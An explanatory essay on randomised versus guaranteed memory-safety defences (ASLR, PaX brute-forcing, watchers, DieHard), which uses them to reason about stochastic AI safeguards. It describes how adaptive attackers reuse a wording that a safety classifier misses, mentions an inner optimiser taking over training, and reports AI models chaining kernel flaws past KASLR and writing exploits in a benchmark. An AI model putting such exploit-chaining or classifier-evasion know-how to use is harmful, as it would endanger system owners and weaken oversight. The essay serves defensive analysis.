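# Probabilistic versus guaranteed protection: what randomised software defences show about stochastic safety measures for AI

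## Memory errors, and what it means for a protection to be probabilistic

Memory protection is the part of computer security that deals with programs that read or write memory they should not. Some of its techniques are probabilistic. Address-space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at random addresses, so an attacker has to guess where things are. An allocator is the part of a program's runtime that hands out and takes back blocks of memory. DieHard, a research allocator, spreads a program's data out at random, so a stray write will probably hit nothing that matters. Other techniques do not depend on chance. A bounds check, for example, tests each access and stops the program before it can reach outside the intended object, whatever the input.

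Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. A classifier trained to spot dangerous requests catches most of them, while a hard limit on what a system can access holds for every request. Software engineers have used both kinds of protection for decades, and their experience is evidence about when one that only probably works is good enough.

### From a mistake to an attack

A program keeps its data in numbered cells of memory and reaches them through pointers, which are stored addresses. A memory error happens when the program reads or writes cells it should not. The classic case is the buffer overflow. For example, a program sets aside 16 cells for a user's name and copies in whatever the user typed without checking the length. A 20-character name then overwrites the next four cells, which may hold unrelated data. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a thesis on a security-hardened processor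 design, classes this as a violation of spatial memory safety.

Temporal safety concerns the lifetime of a block. In a use-after-free, a program returns a block to the allocator but keeps the old pointer and later uses it. If the allocator has since given the block to another part of the program, that use reads or overwrites the other part's data.

Such a mistake can do damage even when nobody attacks the program. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows machines running its Falcon sensor, and one rule used the 21st value in a list. The sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor read past the end of the list and, because it runs inside the operating-system kernel, crashed the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch dated from a February release. Testing had missed it because every test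 rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read that value. CrowdStrike reported in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) that its own analysis and an outside review both found that attackers could not have exploited the bug.

An attacker who exploits a memory error chooses the input deliberately and wants to do more than crash the program. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, splits the usual attack into steps. The attacker supplies input that pushes a pointer out of bounds, or leaves it pointing at freed memory. The program then writes through that pointer and overwrites something valuable, such as the stored address it will jump to when the current function ends. The attacker has to know which address to put there, and the program has to load that address and run the code at it. Some attacks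 need fewer steps. If an overflow can reach a variable called isAdmin, changing it from false to true may be enough. An attacker can also use one corrupted pointer to corrupt more memory.

A bug fix removes one mistake. CrowdStrike's engineers added a bounds check to the function that fetches input strings and corrected the number of inputs. A mitigation leaves the mistake where it is and tries to break a later step for a whole family of mistakes, including those nobody has found yet. ASLR, for instance, goes after the step at which the attacker has to know an address. (Usage varies. In CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) the US cybersecurity agency also applies "mitigation" to memory-safe languages, which prevent the mistake in the first place.)

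The case for mitigations is that finding and fixing every bug is infeasible, as Szekeres and colleagues put it. Miller (2020), presenting Microsoft's experience, gave the example of a memory error in the Windows kernel that Miller had introduced four years earlier. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* describes a Microsoft strategy of removing bugs, breaking exploitation techniques and containing damage. By Miller's account, exploitation had become more expensive and most vulnerabilities had no known exploitation, though some may have gone undetected because a careful attacker leaves few traces.

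### Probabilistic protection and deterministic guarantees

Szekeres and colleagues call a protection probabilistic if it relies on randomisation or encryption, and therefore on a secret. An attack on such a protection always has a non-zero probability of success. They write that for a deterministic protection this probability can be zero, but is not necessarily.

The "or above" is there because a deterministic protection enforces some rule every time, but the rule may be too narrow to stop the attack. For example, W⊕X ("write xor execute") allows a page of memory to be writable or executable but never both. Modern processors can enforce this with almost no overhead, and it prevents attackers from injecting new code and running it. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming, which chains together pieces of code already in the program and so works without breaking the rule.

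A deterministic guarantee is a property that holds for every input provided that the stated assumptions hold, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the property. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) collects cases in which such assumptions failed. Researchers proved that information flows through seL4, a small operating-system kernel, only as its security policy permits. Five years later, Spectre, a side channel in the processor, violated that property at a level below the one the proof covered. Other researchers traced a bug in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, to an axiom that was false in practice. Rust enforces memory safety, but not inside the unsafe C libraries that a Rust program may call. A simpler check failed in the same way before the CrowdStrike crash, when a validator checked the fatal rules on the false assumption that the sensor would supply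 21 values.

Proofs still have value. Böhme counts seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems, and proving seL4 correct uncovered 144 bugs in early versions of the kernel.

The kind of protection a piece of hardware provides can depend on the assumed attacker. With memory tagging, the processor compares a small tag on each pointer with a tag on the block it points to, and faults when they differ. Engineers had used Arm's version for probabilistic checks, mostly while testing software. In *Color My World*, Liljestrand, Chinea and colleagues (2022) argued that this use fails against the standard adversary in the research literature, who can already read and write memory at will. They designed a deterministic scheme for the same hardware, in which the compiler sorts data into safety classes and protects the data it has classed as safe from errors elsewhere in the program.

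### Where the chance comes from

"Stochastic" can mean that an algorithm makes random choices or that a fixed algorithm receives random inputs. The mathematics is similar, but the two cases behave very differently under attack. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) warns against confusing them.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (Aspnes, 2020) uses a card game to show why. A dealer lays three cards face down, one of them the queen of spades. Turning over a card costs the player a dollar, and finding the queen pays two. A player who always turns the cards in the same order loses a dollar every round to a dealer who puts the queen last. If the queen is equally likely to be in each place, the same player turns over two cards on average and breaks even, but this depends on an assumption about the dealer. A player who turns the cards in a random order breaks even on average wherever the dealer puts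 the queen.

In symbols, let x be the input, r the defender's random draws, and ε a small number. The player who shuffles has a bound of the form

for every x: Pr over r [failure on x] ≤ ε

while the player who trusts the dealer has

Pr over x drawn from D [failure on x] ≤ ε

where D is some assumed distribution of inputs. A *randomised defence* offers the upper bound. If a server puts a vital table in one of 256 places at random, an attack that depends on a particular address has a 1 in 256 chance, whichever address the attacker picked. A *statistical safeguard* offers the lower one. Say a classifier misses 1% of the harmful requests in a test set. That 1% describes the test set. Someone who finds a wording that the classifier misses can send that wording every time, and then the failure rate is 100%.

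The lower bound is still useful when nobody is choosing inputs to cause trouble. In *Distributional Analysis*, Roughgarden (2020) recommends distributional analysis for specialised applications where the designer understands the inputs in detail, but cautions that for some problems it leads designers to overfit to one assumed distribution. CrowdStrike's tests are a fairly good example of such overfitting, since they covered only rules with wildcards and a later rule had none.

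The upper bound applies only to inputs chosen without knowledge of the random draws. *Proving probabilistic correctness statements*, a paper on randomised algorithms for distributed systems, treats the random choices and the adversary as separate kinds of uncertainty, and the bounds it considers hold against all "admissible" adversaries. A dealer who sees the player's order before placing the queen goes back to winning. The software equivalent is an information leak, a flaw or side effect that reveals part of the secret. Szekeres and colleagues judged that leaks can completely undermine a randomised defence, however many possibilities it draws from. The draws must also be unpredictable. Computers mostly use pseudo-random generators instead of coins, and *Fundamentals of Computing* says this is done "in hope, rarely supported by proofs", that the output is random enough.

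### What repetition does

An attacker can often try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and over 99% in five hundred. For a randomised defence, p depends on the entropy of the secret. A secret with N bits of entropy has 2^N equally likely values, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^N.

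| Entropy | One attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 in 256 | 32% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 0.15% | 14% | over 99.99% |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.000002% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Algorithm designers usually view repetition more favourably. Aspnes describes a test of whether two polynomials are equal, which evaluates both at a random whole number and compares the results. For polynomials of degree d and a range of r numbers, the test wrongly passes an unequal pair with probability at most d/r. After k trials that probability is at most (d/r)^k, which shrinks fast. Every extra trial helps the person checking, because a single number at which the polynomials differ proves them unequal, whereas every extra attempt at an attack helps the attacker, who needs only one success.

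The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often are not. The table holds if the program draws a new secret after each failure. If the secret stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess. An attacker with 256 guesses at an 8-bit secret is then certain to find it, compared with a 63% chance if the program drew a new secret each time.

Attempts against a fixed classifier fail to be independent in a different way. Repeating a blocked request gains nothing, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses inputs to defeat it, can learn from each refusal and raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A request that gets through once will get through again, on every copy of the classifier. Copies of a system share their flaws, which is why one CrowdStrike file could crash so many machines on the same day. Multiplying the machines' individual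 failure rates together would have greatly underestimated the chance of so many crashing at once.

### The question for AI

A forum comment by a user called jimrandomh applies the software distinction to AI. Jimrandomh starts with OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat every crash as a security problem, and attributes the need for such paranoia largely to the C language. In C, one corrupted pointer helps an attacker corrupt others, and this can become a chain reaction that ends with the attacker controlling the whole program. *Entry-point strategies* use memory-safe languages, code review, and linters (tools that flag suspicious code) to try to deny the attacker any place to start. *Mitigation strategies*, which in jimrandomh's list include ASLR, W⊕X and sandboxing, try to limit what the attacker gains from each foothold so that the chain reaction dies out.

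For AI, the comment classes decision theory, formal verification and philosophical deconfusion as work on entry points, and neural network transparency and ALBA as mitigations. ALBA is a proposal for building a capable, aligned AI in steps from weaker ones.

Whether a protection is an entry-point strategy or a mitigation does not determine whether it is guaranteed or probabilistic. Code review is an entry-point strategy even though reviewers miss things, while W⊕X is a mitigation that the processor enforces every time. Classifying an AI safeguard by jimrandomh's distinction therefore leaves open whether it holds for all inputs or only for most and, if only for most, whether the chance comes from the defender's random draws or from the inputs.

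Another commenter objected to the part about C. They argued that a safety-critical system that does something its designers thought impossible is a serious risk in any language, because it shows that the designers misunderstood the system, including its safety properties. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any calculated failure probability, since the calculation depends on how well people understand the system.

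jimrandomh considers computer security still a failure in an important sense, since determined and competent attackers usually succeed. But it has a rough measure of progress in the market price of a working exploit chain, a set of exploits that together take an attacker all the way in. Böhme cites a study of two brokers whose prices for a full chain against an iPhone or Android phone climbed until 2019 and then held at $2.5–3 million; a third broker later announced an offer of $20 million. Prices also depend on how badly buyers want in and on how good the attackers' tools are. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, called the exploit-writing ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview a step change over earlier models, and in internal tests it assembled complete attack chains. If that skill becomes cheap, the price of a chain could fall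 without any defence having got worse.

In the comment, jimrandomh judges that AI safety has no measure even that good, and tentatively suggests two candidates. One is how much optimisation pressure a concept can take before a system finds a perverse way of satisfying it. The other is how much control an optimiser that arises inside a larger training process needs at the start to take over that process. But jimrandomh concedes that nobody can yet define either precisely enough to measure it.

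## Address-space layout randomisation, and how it is guessed or leaked

PaX, a security patch for Linux, was the first implementation of address-space layout randomisation. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, dates it to 2000. PaX also enforces W⊕X, and the two defences depend on each other. With W⊕X in force, attackers have to reuse code already in memory, usually from libc, the standard C library, which every Unix program loads and which includes a function for running arbitrary commands.

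To use that function, an attacker has to overwrite a stored address with the function's own address. Without randomisation, the function sits at the same address on every machine that runs the same software, so an attack that works on the attacker's own computer works on all of them. ASLR varies the address, so the same attack can send the program to the wrong place, which usually crashes it. The PaX developers wrote in their design document that they wanted a class of exploits to fail "with a quantifiable probability" and the resulting crashes to make attacks detectable.

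### What PaX randomises

On 32-bit Intel machines, PaX divides a program's memory into three areas. The executable area holds the program's own code and static data. The mapped area holds libraries such as libc and the heap, where the program allocates memory as it runs. The stack holds the working data of the functions currently running, including the addresses they will return to. When the program starts, PaX shifts each area by its own random offset. The offsets have 16 bits of entropy for the executable and mapped areas and 24 bits for the stack, according to *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004).

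PaX randomises only 16 of the 32 bits in the address of mapped memory, and there is little room for more. Mapped memory has to start on a boundary between 4,096-byte pages, which fixes the lowest 12 bits. PaX also leaves the top 4 bits unchanged so that programs can still find room for large blocks. Shacham and colleagues estimated that no scheme working at run time could randomise more than 20 bits on a 32-bit machine without major changes to how it manages memory.

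PaX chooses the offsets once, when the program starts, and any copy the program makes of itself inherits them. Apache, a widely used web server, handles connections with a pool of child processes copied from one parent. If a wrong guess crashes a child, the parent replaces it with one that has the same layout, so the attacker can guess again.

### Guessing 16 bits

Shacham and colleagues measured how long the guessing takes. The then-current version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they added one, modelled on a flaw in an Oracle add-on. In the usual attack of this kind, the attacker has to know where both the stack and libc are. That means guessing 40 bits at once, or doing about 25 bits' worth of work if the two offsets can be found one after the other. Shacham and colleagues didn't need the stack's location, because the stack already contained a pointer they could use, so they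 had to guess only the 16 bits of the mapped area.

The attackers could tell from outside whether a guess was right, because the connection hung for 16 seconds after a right guess and closed immediately after a wrong one. They needed at most 65,536 guesses, and 32,768 on average. In ten trials over a 100 Mbps network, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216, or roughly 150 guesses a second. Each guess used about 200 bytes of network traffic, so trying all 65,536 would use about 13 megabytes.

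"On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" concluded that on 32-bit machines the only benefit of PaX-like randomisation was to slightly slow worms, which are programs that spread by attacking one machine from another.

### Why a new layout for every guess only doubles the work

Shacham and colleagues showed that choosing a new layout after every failed guess helps little, even though it stops the attacker from working through the possible layouts one by one.

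Suppose the secret has n bits. If it stays fixed, the attacker never needs to try the same value twice. The right value is equally likely to be first, second or last in whatever order the attacker uses, so each position has probability 1/2^n. With four possible values, for example, the third guess is the successful one with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. The expected number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + 2^n) / 2^n = (2^n + 1) / 2

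or about 2^(n−1).

If the layout changes after every guess, each guess succeeds with probability p = 1/2^n regardless of what came before. Call the expected number of guesses E. The attacker always makes one guess, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the attacker is back at the start:

E = 1 + (1 − p)E

which gives E = 1/p = 2^n. That is twice as many as before, the same as adding a single bit of entropy. No schedule can do better, since changing the layout twice between two guesses achieves nothing. Against Apache it would have meant 65,536 guesses on average, or about seven minutes of guessing.

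The gain is small because a wrong guess rules out only one possibility in 65,536, and a new layout removes only that knowledge. Adding entropy is far more effective because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The table scales the 216 seconds to larger secrets, assuming the same guessing speed.

| Random bits | Average time, fixed layout | Average time, new layout after each guess |
|---|---|---|
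| 16 | 216 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes | 2 hours |
| 24 | 15 hours | 31 hours |
| 32 | 163 days | 11 months |
| 40 | 115 years | 230 years |

*DieHarder* (Novark and Berger, 2010), a paper on a randomised allocator, gives the 163-day figure for 64-bit systems and points out that this is long enough to find the underlying bug, fix it and redeploy the program. Shacham and colleagues had also recommended moving to 64-bit machines, which they expected to have at least 40 bits available for randomisation. They thought a guessing attack on that many bits was unlikely to go unnoticed. However, a 32-bit program gains no protection from being moved to a 64-bit machine.

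### How many guesses the attacker gets

Brad Spengler, the developer of grsecurity, a set of Linux security patches that included PaX, thought the experiment was unfair. *Re* (Eren, 2004), a message to the Dailydave security mailing list, quotes his reply in full. Spengler objected that the researchers had attacked over a local network, where connecting is about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and that their Apache server accepted 150 simultaneous connections, which other server programs would not. He added that they had picked a specific kind of bug and relied on a peculiarity of Apache's stack that saved them from guessing another 24 bits.

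A hundredfold delay would give little protection, since it would only lengthen the attack from 216 seconds to six hours. The 24 extra bits could matter much more. An attacker who had to guess all 40 bits together would need 115 years at the speed of the experiment, but one who could find the two offsets separately would need only about 31 hours.

Spengler's best point was that the experiment left out part of the defence. PaX's developers had suggested combining ASLR with a program that detects crashes and reacts to them, which Shacham and colleagues call a watcher. Spengler wrote that a real watcher would act after fewer than five crashes within a wide time interval, but the researchers seemed to imagine one that allowed thousands.

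The arithmetic supports Spengler here. An attacker who makes k guesses at a fixed n-bit secret succeeds with probability k/2^n. If a watcher permits five guesses at a 16-bit secret, the attacker succeeds about once in 13,000 attacks (5/65,536). With the same secret and no limit on guesses, the attacker can try every value and always succeeds. Changing the layout between guesses would barely alter the one-in-13,000 figure, because five wrong guesses rule out very few of the possible values.

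Shacham and colleagues had considered and rejected watchers. A watcher that only alerts an administrator is too slow if the attack is over in 216 seconds. One that shuts the server down gives attackers an easy way to take it offline, and Shacham and colleagues cited an estimate that an hour of downtime cost Amazon about $180,000. One that blocks the sender fails against an attacker with a large network of hijacked computers, each of which needs to connect only once. Novark and Berger later doubted watchers for the same reason.

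An attacker can also stay below the watcher's threshold. If the watcher reacts to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker who makes nine guesses a minute gets in after two and a half days on average. This works because the interval is short. With a limit of four crashes a day, the same attacker would need about 22 years. The watcher could count crashes on the server itself, wherever the guesses came from, so an attacker couldn't get around this limit by using hijacked computers, as they can with a block on senders.

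The drawback is that anyone who can crash the server five times can shut it down. Spengler accepted this, asking whether an hour of downtime would cost Amazon more than 100,000 stolen credit card numbers. Evans and colleagues likewise count an attack that only crashes the program as a success for the defence. Shacham and colleagues had already argued that it is hard to tell a dangerous bug from one that only causes crashes. For several days in 2002, Apache's developers believed that on 32-bit platforms one flaw could do no more than crash the server, until somebody published a working exploit. Spengler answered that PaX does not log every ordinary crash as an attack, and that it can save a copy of the program's memory at each detected attempt. An administrator could have someone analyse that copy and find the bug, so an attacker whose guesses are detected risks losing the use of it.

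Whether Shacham and colleagues or Spengler were right about ASLR in practice depends on whether users ran a system that detected crashes and reacted to them. The PaX overview assumes such a system alongside randomisation and non-executable memory, but PaX did not include one. In a forum thread, *regarding pax*, the PaX Team (2006) wrote that PaX itself had never done anything to deter brute-force guessing and left this to the people who integrated it into their systems. Grsecurity had included a crash limit for a few years by then. In a 2015 discussion on LWN, a Linux news site, a PaX developer was still complaining that most other implementations left out the reaction mechanism, even though it "bounds the probability of success". Shacham and colleagues therefore gave a fair account of the protection many users had, while Spengler was defending the intended design.

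A limit on guesses also protects a single server better than it protects a large group of servers. An attacker who made five guesses at each of 100,000 servers would succeed between seven and eight times on average, and would cause a great many crashes. The limit would probably stop someone who wants one particular company's data, but probably not someone who would accept any server.

### When changing the layout does help

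Evans and colleagues examined re-randomisation more generally, under the name moving target defence. Such a defence keeps changing the system so that it will have changed again by the time the attacker is ready. They found that the benefit of these changes depends on what the attacker is trying to learn, and that in many cases there is no benefit.

Some attacks don't use the random addresses. An attacker who overflows a buffer into a nearby variable such as isAdmin needs only the distance between the buffer and the variable, which standard ASLR leaves unchanged when both lie in the same structure. Changing the layout every second wouldn't stop this attack, or one that makes the program work out the random addresses itself, since the program always has the current ones.

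Other attackers make the target bigger. They fill memory with many copies of what they want the program to reach, or pad it so that a jump to any of 128 neighbouring addresses works. The padding saves them up to 7 bits of guessing. Re-randomisation at most doubles the expected time for these attacks, as it does for plain guessing.

Re-randomisation can help much more against attackers who learn a secret piece by piece than against those who must guess it all at once. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a four-byte key has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, but an attacker who can test each byte separately needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same weakness in stack canaries, secret values that a program places next to a return address and checks before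 using that address. If the canary stays the same after a crash, an attacker can find it one byte at a time.

Here, changing the key makes the attacker lose any bytes already found. Suppose the defender changes the key after every m guesses, so that the attacker has to find all four bytes within m guesses or start again. For m up to 256, the number of keys the attacker would find in time, out of 2^32 possible keys, is the number of ways to choose 4 things from m. The table applies this to an attacker making 150 guesses a second, the speed of the Apache experiment.

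| New key after | Chance per key | Guesses for a 90% chance of success | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | – | under 1,024 | under 7 seconds |
| 100 guesses | 1 in 1,100 | 250,000 | 28 minutes |
| 15 guesses | 1 in 3 million | 109 million | 8 days |
| 4 guesses | 1 in 4.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 years |

Evans and colleagues judged a change after every 50 or 100 guesses to be ineffective, and the 28-minute figure supports their judgement. Changing keys after every few network messages may be practical, since they report a system that changed the keys of a related defence every 100 milliseconds and increased running time by an average of 14%. At 150 guesses a second, that is one change per 15 guesses, as in the third row of the table.

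They also suggest changing the key whenever the program crashes, which adds less overhead and catches many wrong guesses. An attacker who can test guesses without causing a crash would get around this, so they favour changing the key at regular intervals as well.

Some attackers can get everything they need from a single reply and build the attack automatically, so they can use the secret within about two network round trips of learning it. The defender would have to change the layout within that time, which is impractical for most services.

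### Proving a bound

All these calculations assume a particular way of attacking. Ochoa and colleagues borrowed a method from cryptography to get bounds that hold for any attacker with a given number of attempts. They write the defence as a short probabilistic program and treat the attack as a game against it. The attacker knows the vulnerable program and can send inputs and see the outputs, but cannot see the random draws. The attacker wins by sending an input that triggers the memory error without crashing the program.

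They then compare this game with an ideal one, in which the program detects every such error and always crashes. The two games behave identically except when the attacker guesses the secret. The attacker's chance of winning the real game can therefore be no greater than the chance of guessing it. For ASLR with a new layout before each input, the bound on q attempts is

q × |Valid| / 2^n

where |Valid| is the number of addresses at which the program can continue without crashing. This is deliberately pessimistic, because many such addresses would be useless to a real attacker. If the layout stays fixed, the denominator becomes 2^n − q. For small q that hardly changes anything, in keeping with the result about re-randomisation.

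In a numerical example, they assume 2^16 valid addresses, about the number of reusable code fragments in a large program. They allow 2^25 attempts, at one per millisecond, before someone blocks the attacker. They say this would take over nine days, but it would take a little over nine hours. With 64-bit addresses the bound is 2^−23, or 1 in 8 million. With 32-bit addresses the formula gives a value above 1, so it gives no guarantee. Both figures generously assume that every bit of an address is random. PaX randomised 16 of 32 bits for libraries, and Novark and Berger credited 64-bit systems with 32 random bits.

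Ochoa and colleagues account for a leak of λ bits by subtracting them from the entropy, so that the bound for q further attempts becomes

q × |Valid| / (2^(n−λ) − q)

If the leak covers the whole secret, the bound disappears.

One variant does not need secrecy. The defender runs two copies of the program with different secrets, feeds both the same input and stops them if their outputs differ. An input that contains the right value for one copy contains the wrong value for the other, so at least one copy crashes. Ochoa and colleagues prove that the attacker's probability of success is zero, even if both secrets have leaked. Evans and colleagues describe a version in which all of one copy's addresses begin with a 0 and all of the other's with a 1, so no absolute address is valid in both.

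This turns a randomised defence into a deterministic guarantee, but only against attacks that need the secret value. An overflow into a neighbouring variable still works on both copies. The copies must also behave identically on harmless inputs, which is difficult if a program does several things at once and their timing varies. Every request has to run twice, and Ochoa and colleagues themselves question whether that would be any faster than adding a run-time check to the program.

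### One pointer is enough

Leaks matter so much for ASLR because PaX and most of its successors shift each area as a single block. Suppose one function always sits 300,000 bytes into libc and another 500,000 bytes in. An attacker who sees a pointer to the first function can add 200,000 to get the address of the second. The same arithmetic works for everything else in the area. A single leaked pointer therefore reveals the area's entire random offset, whether that offset has 16 bits of entropy or, on a 64-bit machine, 40. The offsets of other areas stay secret unless those areas contain pointers that the attacker can also read.

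Such leaks were known before the Apache experiment. Shacham and colleagues mention a 2002 article that showed how to calculate PaX's library offset from a return address read from the stack. Evans and colleagues describe leaks from error messages and from a common C function that can copy text without marking where it ends. A program that prints such an unmarked copy also prints whatever follows it in memory, which may include pointers.

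A leak is also harder to notice, because reading a pointer often causes no crashes, while guessing causes thousands. Spengler's watcher, which makes guessing much less likely to succeed, would detect nothing unusual during such a leak.

One response is to randomise more finely, for example by shuffling the order of functions inside a library, so that one pointer reveals less about the rest. Shacham and colleagues estimated that doing this when compiling the library would add 10 to 12 bits of randomness. But every program on the machine would share the same shuffled library, so any user of the machine, or anyone who had broken into one server on it, could look up the order. They noted that shuffling again each time a program starts would interfere with how programs share memory and find functions, and they did not find a satisfactory design.

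### Language models against KASLR

KASLR applies the same idea to the operating-system kernel, loading it at a new location each time the machine starts. An attacker who has an ordinary account and wants full control of the machine can often exploit a flaw that allows writing to kernel memory. With KASLR, the attacker doesn't know what is stored where. Guessing is risky because a wrong write to the kernel can crash the whole machine, as CrowdStrike's bad read did.

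In April 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos Preview on this kind of problem. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that allow writing out of bounds, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans of the code it had not managed to exploit any of those remotely. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences, of which KASLR is one. (The model did write a remote exploit for FreeBSD, whose kernel is not randomised and where another standard check was also missing.)

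The model did much better when it started from a local account. In nearly a dozen cases, according to the report, it chained two, three or sometimes four flaws into a working attack on the Linux kernel. In one, it used the first flaw to get past KASLR, a second to read an important data structure and a third to write to memory the kernel had already freed. In another, the kernel revealed one of its own pointers by design, so the leak was not a memory error.

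Two attacks on flaws that Linux developers had already fixed show in more detail what KASLR does and doesn't protect. One began with a flaw that let the model read kernel memory one byte at a time. A table of kernel addresses sits in the same place on every machine, so eight such reads gave the model one complete address, and from it the location of the kernel's code. The model needed more reads to find the kernel's dynamically allocated data, which has a separate random offset, and a second flaw to take control. The whole process took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

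The other attack exploited the fact that two pages of physical memory were adjacent, so it did not need the kernel's address and did not have to defeat KASLR. In Evans and colleagues' terms this is circumvention, which no amount of entropy prevents.

Carlini and colleagues say that some defences make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible", and that a model run on a large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that work mainly by making attacks tedious to become considerably weaker, but say that "hard barriers (like KASLR or W^X)" remain important.

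The report calls KASLR a hard barrier, even though KASLR is probabilistic and the same model got past it repeatedly. The report doesn't define the term, but its description of KASLR suggests it means a barrier that persistence alone can't overcome. An attacker who can write to memory but doesn't know the target's address can't learn it by working harder on the same flaw. The address has to come from somewhere else, usually a second flaw.

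The distinction between barriers and friction is reasonable, but looking for the second flaw is also tedious work that language models are good at. Whether KASLR acts as a barrier or as friction therefore depends on how many leaks the attacker can reach. An attacker with a local account can call the kernel in many ways and examine what it returns, so KASLR looks rather like friction in that case. A remote attacker sees much less, which may be part of why the remote attacks failed, though Carlini and colleagues did not test each defence separately. W⊕X is a barrier in a different sense, since it has no secret to leak.

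The Apache experiment further blurs the distinction between friction and a barrier. Sixteen bits of entropy are only friction when an attacker has unlimited guesses, since repeated guessing defeats them in 216 seconds, but they are much closer to a barrier when the attacker is limited to five guesses.

A larger test followed in May. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave AI agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, and asked for working exploits. They first ran every case with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on. The table shows how many times the two strongest models succeeded in each condition.

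| Target | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 |

The defences stopped most of the attacks, including most of those on the kernel. It is hard to say how much of this is due to randomisation, because Wang and colleagues switched ASLR on together with stack canaries for ordinary programs, and KASLR together with limits on what unprivileged users can ask of the kernel. They also repeated only the cases that had succeeded, once each, so some would probably have failed the second time even without the defences.

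On the other hand, the conditions suited the attacker. The agents could interact with a target repeatedly and reset it to a clean state, so they faced nothing like Spengler's watcher. Some of their methods for beating ASLR depended on this. They overwrote only the low end of a pointer, leaving its random part intact, and guessed the few bits that remained. For KASLR, some used side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. However, the limit of two hours per task may understate what the models can do. With six hours and the defences off, Mythos Preview was still adding successes when time ran out.

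Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws from turning known flaws into exploits. Both abilities matter here, though the review does not discuss KASLR. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws (90% interval 3 to 13 months), but its advantage in finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 average in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. On curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

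The second ability determines how long KASLR remains a barrier, because an attacker with a blind write knows how to use a leak but still has to find one. The rise in reported flaws suggests that leaks are becoming easier to find, whether because of better models or bigger budgets. Defenders benefit from the same searches, because when they find and fix a leak first, an attacker who was relying on it has to find another.

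## Randomised memory allocators: DieHard and DieHarder

ASLR moves the heap as a single block, so it does not stop an overflow from one object into its neighbour. A randomised allocator places each object separately at random, which makes the distances between objects unpredictable too.

Berger and Zorn (2006) designed DieHard, a randomised memory allocator, mainly to protect programs from their own bugs. Some C compilers can add checks that stop a program at its first memory error. This is safe, but Berger and Zorn objected that users are "rarely happy to see their programs suddenly stop". DieHard is designed to let the program carry on and still produce the right output. It replaces the standard allocator, and programmers do not have to rewrite or recompile anything.

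### An approximation to an infinite heap

Berger and Zorn start from an ideal allocator that nobody could build, with an infinitely large heap. It never reuses memory, and it places objects infinitely far apart. On such a heap, an overflow reaches only empty space. If the program frees an object too early and keeps a pointer to it (a dangling pointer), the pointer still leads to the old contents, because nothing has replaced them. A correct program would run exactly as it does on an ordinary heap.

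DieHard approximates this with a heap M times larger than the program needs, where M might be 2. It divides the heap into twelve regions, each reserved for one size class of objects. Slots in the first region hold 8 bytes, and the slot size doubles with each further region until it reaches 16 kilobytes. DieHard rounds each request up to the next size, picks a random slot in that region, and picks again if the slot is already in use. No region may become more than 1/M full, so when M is 2, finding a free slot takes at most two tries on average. Without separate regions, small objects would be scattered over every page of the heap, wasting much of the space between them. Objects larger than 16 kilobytes get their own memory, with an inaccessible page on either side.

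DieHard also keeps its records apart from the data, in a table with one bit per slot that shows whether the slot is in use. The standard Linux allocator stored the size of each object directly in front of it, so a one-byte overflow could corrupt the allocator's records.

### Errors that DieHard rules out

DieHard makes some errors harmless every time. A program may return the same block to the allocator twice (a double free) or return an address that the allocator never handed out (an invalid free). Either mistake can corrupt the records of a conventional allocator. DieHard ignores the request unless the address is the start of a slot and the table shows that slot as in use. It also replaces the C library's text-copying functions with versions that work out where the destination object ends and stop there. This bounds check covers only overflows that go through those functions.

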